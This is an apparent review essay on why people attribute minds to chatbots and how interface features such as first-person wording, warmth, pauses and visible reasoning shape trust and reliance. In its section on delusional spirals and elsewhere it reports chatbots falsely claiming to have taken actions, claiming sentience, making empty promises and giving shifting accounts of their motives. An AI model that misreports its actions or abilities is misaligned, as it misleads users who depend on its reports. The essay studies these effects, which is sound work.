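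Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that much of this behaviour is habit. In one experiment they discussed, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that same computer collected the rating than when a different one did. They seemed to be sparing its feelings, though they denied they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Moon called such responses "mindless" because a few cues, such as words and turn-taking, set off a social routine that people follow without considering whether it fits. If they are right, a user who thanks ChatGPT may have no belief about whether it has a mind.

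In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a *three-factor theory* to explain why people see some things as more human than others, and why some people do so more readily. The first factor is knowledge. People know a lot about being human and little about being anything else, so they reason from their own experience, much as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged what would be hard for an AI by what was hard for them. The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict what is around them, so they may explain a machine's unexpected behaviour in terms of moods and wishes. They also want company, and those who lack it are more likely to find it in a pet or a gadget. The theory therefore predicts that the same assistant will seem more like a person to a lonely user than to one with plenty of friends.

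The mental capacities people attribute also vary. In a study published in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare characters such as a baby, a frog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, *agency* (capacities such as planning, remembering and self-control) and *experience* (feelings such as hunger, fear and pleasure). People credited the robot with a fair amount of agency but very little experience. Someone can likewise think that an assistant plans and remembers without thinking that it has feelings.

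The philosopher Daniel Dennett was interested in what people gain by attributing a mind to something. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, such as whether an assistant will send a reminder at nine, and called them stances.

- **The physical stance** would trace the electrical activity in the computers, which is hopeless in practice.
- **The design stance** relies on what the parts are for. The assistant has a scheduler with the reminder in it, so a message should arrive.
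- **The intentional stance** treats the assistant as having beliefs and goals. It knows about the reminder and wants to help, so it will send one.

The intentional stance is quick and requires no knowledge of software. It works well for people and animals, and for a chess program, whose next move is easier to guess if you assume it wants to win. But if an assistant without a scheduler promises a reminder, the intentional stance leads the user to expect a message that will never come. The design stance gives the right answer, provided the user knows what the assistant's setup includes.

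### Belief or make-believe

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer think people are much less confused than these accounts might imply. In a 2023 paper on social robots, they argued that people treat a robot as a *depiction* of a social agent, as they would a puppet. An audience can follow a puppet's adventures and even shout a warning to it while knowing that it is made of cloth and that someone else is responsible for its words. Clark and Fischer wrote about robots, but the idea extends naturally to chatbots. A user may enjoy talking to a character called Claude while knowing that a company's software generates the lines.

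The sociologist Sherry Turkle reported in 1984 that many of ELIZA's users played along with the program by avoiding questions that would make it talk nonsense. They would have had no need to avoid those questions if they had really thought that ELIZA understood them.

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them, most reliably when the system uses language and responds to what they do. This counts against the idea that people are simply fooled, but they could be either acting out of unthinking habit or knowingly pretending. Making people stop and think could help distinguish the two, because a habit should weaken once people notice it, while people who are pretending can continue.

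The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed a similar account of chatbots, which *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) explains by comparison with constellations. A friend can tell you to look up from Orion's belt without either of you believing that there is a hunter in the sky. The pretence is useful because it directs your eyes to the right place. Similarly, a user can read "The museum opens at ten" as if somebody had said it, and then decide whether to believe the claim about the museum.

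Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument but think it fails for apologies. A user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry only adds to the pretence and learns nothing about museums or anything else outside the chatbot.

Promises of action are harder to classify. "I'll remind you at nine" sounds like a statement about the speaker's intentions, but it also implies that a message will arrive, which is either true or false. The comparison with puppets fails here because a puppet can't book a flight, so its audience doesn't need to check whether it has. An assistant with tools can book one, but the same character may also claim to have booked one when no tool call did so. Users who know that the character is fictional still have to work out which of its actions are real.

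### Machines, tools or companions

People also learn what to think about chatbots from advertising, the news and each other. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a short video could change what people believe about language models. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none.

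Each video lasted less than five minutes and matched one of Dennett's stances. The "machine" video explained how a language model generates text. The "tool" video described the tasks language models are good for, and the "companion" video presented them as potential social partners with their own intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how the models learn from data.

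Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
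| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings for cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five of the 40 capacities that the video mentioned, where viewers might simply have repeated what they had heard. The machine and tool videos didn't noticeably lower the ratings. Watching any of the videos made people surer of their answers.

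People's answers about whether a language model has intentions correlated with their answers about free will and self-awareness, which is why intentions are in the group labelled "emotional". Ratings for this group were low even after the companion video. Most participants seem to have thought that language models know and remember things but don't mean anything by what they write.

Seeing more of a mind in language models didn't come with more trust in them. Trust in their outputs was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, with the other two groups in between. People who had watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). Presenting language models as tools or machines would therefore not necessarily make users more cautious,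 since a video about useful tasks is also partly a recommendation.

### From belief to reliance

Ratings of trust don't show what people would do with an answer, so the researchers ran a second study in August 2025 with 604 new participants. Participants watched the videos from the first study, or no video, and then answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. With each question they saw a reply from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the replies were correct, and half contradicted themselves. One of the contradictory replies confirmed that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then stated that scuba diving was completely banned in the area.

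The videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% with no video. The tool video's advantage in trust did not extend to agreement with Theta's answers.

Contradictions mattered much more. Across all groups, people agreed with 85.2% of Theta's consistent replies and 62.3% of its inconsistent ones. The gap was widest among those who had watched the machine video, who agreed with 87.3% of the consistent replies and 57.1% of the inconsistent ones. An explanation of how the text is produced may have made them read more critically.

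That is a modest benefit. Theta's correct replies contradicted themselves as often as its wrong ones, so a contradiction was no clue to the right answer in this study. In ordinary use, contradictions may well be more common in wrong replies, which would make them a better clue. The machine video also didn't protect people from wrong answers that were consistent. Participants couldn't tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, which isn't surprising, because the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer.

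The second study confirmed that the companion video raises mind attribution, and it gave tentative evidence that using an assistant can lower it. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them beforehand. The tool group showed a similar drop, but there was no clear effect across all groups combined. Theta was also much less reliable than a typical assistant, so its replies may have been unusually disappointing.

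Both studies measured the effect of a single video within minutes of viewing, and the questions had no real stakes. Someone who hears for months that an AI is a friend, or who asks it about a failing marriage, might respond differently.

### Intelligence counts for more than feelings

A survey experiment helps explain why people can attribute more of a mind to a chatbot without following its advice more. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. On a scale from 1 to 100, ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

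Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. The average rating was 21.5, but ratings varied widely. About 43% chose the lowest possible score, and half of all participants gave 6 or less.

In a separate task, the same people judged 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each choice, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The answers actually came from people who had done the task before and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants. When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

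People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings to it took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional adviser may seem more volatile or biased, at least on a question about populations. They found no clear link between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and taking its advice, but they did find strong evidence that people who saw more consciousness in it weren't more willing to follow it.

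People who saw ChatGPT as conscious did say that they trusted it more in general. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that seeing ChatGPT as conscious leads people to rely on it, but participants' behaviour in the task contradicts that.

Attributing intelligence to an assistant is correlated with taking its advice, but Chen and colleagues' experiment gives reason for caution about inferring that one causes the other. Their companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, yet people didn't follow Theta's advice more. The increase may have been too small to matter. Alternatively, general enthusiasm for AI may lead some people both to rate it as intelligent and to take its advice.

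Neither study provides much evidence about people who use chatbots for company. In Colombatto and colleagues' sample, people who often used social AI such as Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Frequent users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots did not show this tendency. The heavier users of social AI also took less of ChatGPT's advice about populations. For questions about relationships or mental health, people might value an adviser more if they think it can feel.

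### Nineteen people who reported harm

Some users go much further than a rating of 2 or 3 on a questionnaire. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some were recruited through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. ChatGPT had falsely told him that it was reporting their conversation to OpenAI.

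The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot implying that it is sentient. A language model then checked every message for these.

On average across the 19 people, 21.2% of the chatbot's messages implied or claimed sentience. The definition covers statements of emotion or intention, such as "I love you" or "I wanted this to happen", but not ordinary phrases like "I understand what you are saying". Of the users' messages, 20.6% implied that the chatbot was sentient.

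The rate for misrepresented abilities was higher still, at 36.7%, or 83,342 messages. This category includes the chatbot's claims that it has done physical things, has access to private data, or can keep a promise that it couldn't plausibly keep. It overlaps with empty commitments and false action claims, but also includes romantic roleplay in which the chatbot describes having a body.

Of these two figures, the one for sentience is more reliable. In a small sample, human reviewers confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model had flagged for sentience, but only 5 of the 14 flagged for misrepresented abilities. If that share held throughout the logs, the true rate for misrepresented abilities would be about 13% rather than 37%. Fourteen messages are too few to calculate a correction, though, and the reviewers often disagreed about this category. Moore and colleagues thought the reviewers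 had wrongly rejected at least one message, in which a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground.

In the logs, a false belief about memory sometimes became part of a larger one. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into many conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that the pasted instructions led the model to write like the same character each time. Other users invented greetings or coded phrases to check that the chatbot was still "theirs".

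Chatbots and users also seemed to encourage each other. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was about 2.3 times as likely as usual to imply sentience within the next three messages. After a message implying sentience, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than 50% longer than after other messages. Such claims may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a long conversation may also draw more of them out of the chatbot. The logs aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

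Even in these cases, it is hard to tell belief from make-believe. One participant told the chatbot it was "just an AI", but then reasoned that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Another began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with one of the characters. Either way, participants reported real harm, including damaged careers and relationships, and one of the 19 took their own life while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

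A sample chosen in this way can show that such conversations happen and what they contain, but not how common they are among the more than a billion people who use AI. Without ordinary users of the same chatbots for comparison, there is also no way to know whether 21.2% is unusually high. The finding that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient is partly a result of the selection, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, and treating a chatbot as sentient was one of those signs.

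The results also come mostly from an older model. Where the logs recorded the model, 81% of the material came from GPT-4o and about 12% from GPT-5. The researchers still found delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations but had too few of them to compare the two models.

### The dispute over intentions

Calling any of this an error assumes that the chatbot had no feelings or intentions to detect. That assumption is easy to defend for ELIZA. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that various systems are conscious under several rival views of what consciousness requires. Every view lowered the probability for ELIZA from a starting point of one in six to 3% or less. The researchers included ELIZA to check that their method didn't favour anything that chats a little like a person.

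Language models are a harder case, partly because an intention may not require a feeling. People who deny that current chatbots have intentions usually point to how chatbots produce text. Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in any intent to communicate, or in a model of the world or of the reader. On this view, a model writes "I'm sorry" because people often write it, and it is a mistake to look for a motive behind the sentence.

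Magnus and colleagues also argue that repeating other people's first-person sentences isn't enough to give a chatbot first-person attitudes, which a sincere apology needs. When you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, without becoming angry yourself. Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who has defended the view that chatbots can make authentic apologies.

One of their examples shows how unreliable a chatbot's account of its motives can be. A user asked a chatbot running a Llama model for links to its sources. It declined, and when the user asked why, it replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. The user objected that this made no sense. The chatbot then wrote that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions not to give links, and that it shouldn't have mentioned copyright. A user who had accepted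 the first explanation would have believed the chatbot was concerned about copyright, though it withdrew that explanation one message later. The second explanation could be just as unreliable.

Other philosophers are less sure that chatbots lack mental states. Magnus and colleagues quote Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who wrote in 2024 that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Dennett's position goes further in one respect, since he held that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, then it has them in the only sense that matters.

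By that standard, the case for attributing intentions is stronger for assistants with tools than for plain chatbots. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a flight for under $400. One website is down, so it tries another, and when the cheapest flight is full, it looks at the next day. Saying that it is trying to find a cheap flight predicts these steps far better than anything the user could say about token probabilities. The philosopher Michael Bratman described an intention as a plan that someone has settled on and that continues to guide what they do. An assistant that writes a plan into its context window and works through it has something similar, and a scheduled task persists after the conversation ends.

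If that is an intention, however, it belongs to the assistant as a whole and not to the model. If the entry were deleted from the scheduler, no intention to send the reminder would remain in the model's weights. Sceptics can also reply that an alarm clock persists in its task too, and nobody thinks it intends to wake them. Dennett applied his stance even to a thermostat, as a minimal case. People who find that absurd will think an intention also requires something like understanding or consciousness, so successful predictions won't persuade them that the assistant has one.

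Scientists disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious, as Colombatto and colleagues note. Surveys of users cannot resolve the question, since they measure only what people believe. What a chatbot says about itself is not much help either, because its training text is full of people describing their feelings.

Many of the beliefs that matter in practice can still be checked, because they imply that something will happen. A full apology, for example, includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong, according to the philosopher Nick Smith. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer and then writes, "I'm sorry, I won't make that mistake again." Unless the product has saved a note about the mistake, nothing prevents the same answer the next day, so the user would be wrong to stop checking, whether or not the chatbot was sorry.

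A user who believes that a chatbot is loyal and cares about them may trust its promise to keep a secret. Moore and colleagues classify such promises as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, because the chatbot doesn't control what happens to the conversation.

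## Interface features that change what users believe

After setting a reminder, an assistant could display "Reminder saved for 9:00" or reply in a friendly voice, "Of course! I'll make sure you don't forget." The scheduler holds the same entry either way, but the second reply suggests that someone will be keeping track of the time.

Companies shape such details when they train the model, write its instructions and design its interface. Each detail can mislead users about what they are dealing with.

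| What the user meets | What it may suggest | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "me" | A speaker with views and plans | The model writes in a style that its training and instructions favour |
| A name and a voice | One particular person | The company chose both, and can put a different model behind them |
| Chatty, tailored phrasing | Someone who has thought about this user's question | The model fits its wording to the message, whether or not the facts are right |
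| Praise and emojis | Goodwill | A one-line instruction can produce them |
| Text appearing word by word | Someone typing | The software shows tokens as they arrive, or at a pace it sets |
| A pause | Careful thought | Computation, a busy server or a deliberate delay |
| "Thinking" text | A view of how the model reached its answer | Intermediate text or a summary of it, which may not reflect the model's actual computation |
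| "Searching the web…" | A search in progress | A tool call, if the software ties the message to one |
| "I'm sorry" | Regret, and a resolve to do better | More text, which changes nothing in later chats unless the software stores a note |

### "I", names and voices

The word "I" does little more than indicate who did the searching in "I found three flights", but it implies a feeling in "I loved talking to you". Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* recommends dropping claims of enjoyment and the well-timed "hmm", and argues that this need not make chatbots harder to use.

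In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of first-person wording and speech. They had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text with speech. People who also heard the answers saw the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk in only one of the contexts they tested.

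First-person wording can also make people more careful. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Removing every "I" from a chatbot's answers might therefore weaken some useful warnings.

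There is less evidence about the effect of names. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave an AI a name, more people handed it every problem. But the researchers added other human-like features at the same time, so the name alone may have had no effect.

### Conversational style

Some mental shortcuts encourage people to doubt machines. One is the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style weakens this belief and leads people to trust false information.

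*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list, received false information in reply, and rated how credible it was. Some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and less so for others.

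People trusted the more conversational assistant more. According to Liao and Sundar, its style made them less likely to think of it as a mere machine, which removed a reason to doubt it. The style was a poor reason to trust it more, because an assistant's sensitivity to emotions has little to do with whether it is right about factual questions, such as whether ginger cures cancer.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. In the abstract of an earlier conference version, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to *social presence*, the feeling of being with someone. A conversational style could plausibly increase both social presence and trust. Since everything the assistant told participants was false, the experiment can't show whether the style would have helped people accept true information they would otherwise have doubted.

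The researchers also varied the interface across four groups. One group had no way to check the reply, a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a third could click a button to check the reply, and a fourth had to click the button before continuing.

The icon alone did not lower trust in the assistant. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those given the choice did. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, but the compulsory button avoids that problem because people were assigned to it at random. However, the assistant was always wrong, which is the ideal case for a checking tool. With a good assistant, most checks would confirm the answer, and people might soon stop clicking.

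A drop in trust also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that attaches evidence to each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they relied on its answers about as much and were about as confident.

### Warmth

Even if a chatbot's friendliness doesn't make it wrong more often, it could make people less likely to catch its mistakes. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it might name a tigress from Nepal and northern India, which was right, or a species of mosquito, which was wrong.

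Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the others used one instructed to be warm and friendly. The friendly chatbot's answers gave the same information, but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic together. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjusting for factors such as their trust in chatbots. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when they are uncertain, without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided what to believe, and four of those counted its cheerfulness against it.

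The effect of warmth was statistically significant only for wrong answers, so the paper emphasizes those. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large, with odds 1.9 times as high, and narrowly missed significance. The simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it was right.

Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people answered correctly. It could still have made them accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, because each question had four options and someone who rejected one wrong answer could choose another. The study also compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one, since participants rated the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm version 5.66.

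Warmth also did not clearly change whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Some participants underestimated the chatbot and rejected correct answers because they thought a question was too hard for it.

Opening more websites didn't predict better results, but people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. This is weak grounds for preferring a second chatbot to a search engine, because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree and had the chatbot give the most common mistake from the search results. A web search would often have led people back to the same mistake.

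Other research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots. They also cite a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse advice.

### Text that appears word by word

Most chatbots display a reply bit by bit, which can look like someone typing. The appearance is partly accurate, because a language model produces its text one token at a time. Displaying the reply this way also lets people start reading early and stop a reply that is going wrong.

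An interface can also mislead users by displaying a reply before the model has finished it. A person who writes "I've set your reminder" has normally set it already. A chatbot's opening words can appear before the model has made a tool call, so users may read "I'm setting that up now" before a call that fails or is never made.

Chat software can also control how fast a reply appears. In an experiment on delays, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) displayed every reply at 25 tokens per second. Because they kept this speed constant, their results concern the wait before the first word, not the effect of watching words appear.

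### Pauses that look like thought

Tan and colleagues had 240 Americans use GPT-4o for tasks such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model started on its answer immediately and the software held the text back until the time was up, so the longer waits involved no extra processing.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11). The 2-second group also found the replies less useful than the 9-second group did. The groups didn't differ clearly in trust, in how many messages they sent or in how often they copied the text.

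Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it made little or no difference to them. Some suspected a bad connection or another technical fault, mainly after the longest waits.

Slowness can have the opposite effect in other settings. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays reduced people's trust in computer-generated characters and their willingness to keep talking to them. Most people preferred the fastest system. They may find a ten-second silence awkward when chatting with a character, even if they would accept it from a tool writing a slogan.

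Users who believe that a slower answer is a more careful one are sometimes right. Many assistants offer a slower mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and it can be more accurate. A user who has selected that mode has some reason to expect a better answer after a long wait. A busy server or an artificial delay causes much the same pause but doesn't improve the answer.

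### Progress messages

Tan and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying the message "Analyzing your request..." during a wait made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. The message gives users almost no information, since it would be true of any request.

A model can write "I searched the web" in a reply without having searched. The status message "Searching the web" is better evidence of a search if the software displays it only while a search tool is running. But users can't easily tell which status messages depend on a real tool call and which ones a designer added to fill the time while they wait.

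### Visible reasoning

Some assistants show text under a heading such as "Thinking" before they answer. This text may come from a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text the model writes before its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes this trace from the version users see, which software may have shortened or rearranged.

Users can easily take a chatbot's reasoning trace for a record of how the model reached its answer. But researchers have found that a trace may not reflect the model's internal computation, and that a model can reach a correct answer even when its trace makes no sense. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show what appear to be summaries of these traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

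Their experiment tested whether such text helps people judge answers they can't check. The participants had finished secondary school and judged an AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

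| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the study's figures for accuracy and for right answers accepted. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. These figures support a milder conclusion than that of Palod and colleagues, who conclude that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct.

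The study defines *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the trace. Showing an argument in favour of the answer looks more worrying, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so gaps of a few points mean little. The summary, which is closest to what users of the big commercial assistants see, made at most a small difference. People found traces and summaries the least helpful explanations for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, so many seem not to have taken the text for a clear view of its reasoning.

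### Apologies

A chatbot that has made a mistake will often apologise and offer a corrected answer. The correction can help for the rest of that conversation, even if nothing carries over to the next one.

The best evidence on whether apologies restore trust comes from research on robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reported in 2023 that after a robot made repeated mistakes, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore people's view of it as trustworthy. Human-like design may make people more lenient, though. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it seemed more human.

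### Is this deception?

Such features can mislead users without anyone telling a lie. The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term *banal deception* for the everyday illusions that make technology pleasant and easy to use. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, applies the idea to chatbots. People normally assume that what they hear is true unless something seems wrong, and a fluent, human-sounding reply gives them little reason to doubt it. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive, because designers can set up the conversation to take advantage of people's mental shortcuts.

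The charge of deception fits some features better than others. A company that delays replies to make them seem more thoughtful is knowingly giving users a false impression. If it displays words as the model produces them, users see a real process, even if it reminds them of typing. A friendly tone is harder to classify because it isn't a factual claim but may still affect whether people accept what the chatbot says.

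Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT. Over half had come across oversimplified information, and 42% outdated information. The survey therefore covers errors that users noticed, and gives little evidence on whether voices, pauses or emojis deceive them. In interviews, 12 of the participants described becoming more cautious after finding errors, though some also came to trust ChatGPT more as they discovered what it was good for. People can learn caution this way only if they recognise the errors.

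In Natale's view, users benefit from banal deception and help sustain it, so it isn't simply bad for them. For example, a driver who hears "turn left" from a navigation app gains nothing from being reminded that the app can't see the road.

### The case against the chatbot itself

Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* that the resemblance to human conversation makes chatbots convenient but also activates misleading ideas about AI. On this view, removing emojis would not solve the main problem.

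*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with older tools. A search engine lists sources that people have to compare, and a spreadsheet shows the formulas behind its results. A chatbot usually gives one finished answer, so users don't see what it left out. The format also resembles a cooperative exchange of questions and answers, in which people may not think to dispute the last reply. Adding references may even make this worse by suggesting that someone has already checked the answer.

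*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly argues that the "single, authoritative voice" of today's chatbots weakens critical thinking and narrows the range of beliefs. Both works rely mainly on earlier research. To separate the effect of the chat format from that of the model, researchers would have to give people the same information with and without a conversation.

In a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues, as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation. This gives some support to the critics' view that the format itself affects what users believe.

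However, the same features make these systems usable. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people completed 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search engine. Participants saved time and effort with the chatbot and found it more satisfying. They also felt more successful with it, although they did equally well with both.

Many users also seem to resist the illusion, or at least not to act on it. Most of the people who noticed the delays in Tan and colleagues' study didn't read them as thought, and many of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked every answer. Videos that presented language models as companions led people to see more of a mind in the models, but not to follow an assistant's answers more often. Tech Policy Press accepts that most people know they aren't talking to a human, but argues that chatbots create a sense of connection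 anyway, so it doubts that disclosure is enough. The experiments on conversational style and warmth give this argument some support, at least for small effects on trust and agreement.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots have benefits but want more investment in specialised tools that don't work through conversation. For reminders, such a tool could be a form with a time field and a "Save" button. The form would show people that the product can set reminders, and a saved entry would confirm that it had set one. But a form handles only the requests its designers foresaw, while a text box also accepts requests like "remind me when the rent goes up".

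### AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned in an August 2025 essay against building "seemingly conscious AI", which shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has any experience. He thinks that companies could soon produce it by combining fluent language, memory, an empathetic personality and claims of inner experience, and that many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights. He sees this as a dangerous distraction from the needs of people and animals, so he wants companies to leave such signs out on purpose.

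*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious soon, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of it. If so, training a model never to mention feelings could hide evidence those assessments need. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sebo have proposed that an AI's design should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual moral status. By that standard, a chatbot shouldn't say it will miss the user if it has no feelings, or come across as a mere tool if it has them.

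## Accepting wrong answers

Counting how often people follow wrong advice is not enough on its own to show whether they rely on a chatbot appropriately. A person who ignores everything the chatbot writes will never follow a wrong answer, but only by giving up the benefit of the right ones.

### Two rates instead of one

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on *appropriate reliance*, which means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. People can fail at this by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting right advice (underreliance).

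Suppose Ana and Ben each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions with help from an assistant that answers 14 of them correctly. Each follows its advice 14 times.

| Invented example | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Right advice rejected | 1 of 14 (7%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Questions answered correctly | 18 | 12 |

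Ana and Ben both agree with the assistant 70% of the time, but only Ana relies on it appropriately. Ben follows right and wrong advice about equally often, and he would have got 14 questions right by accepting everything. Both error rates are needed, because a user who accepts everything never rejects right advice, and one who rejects everything never accepts wrong advice.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the advice had any influence, because Ben may have believed the same wrong answers before he saw it. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let people change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that count only initial disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right:

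relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the AI was right and the person wrong

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both.

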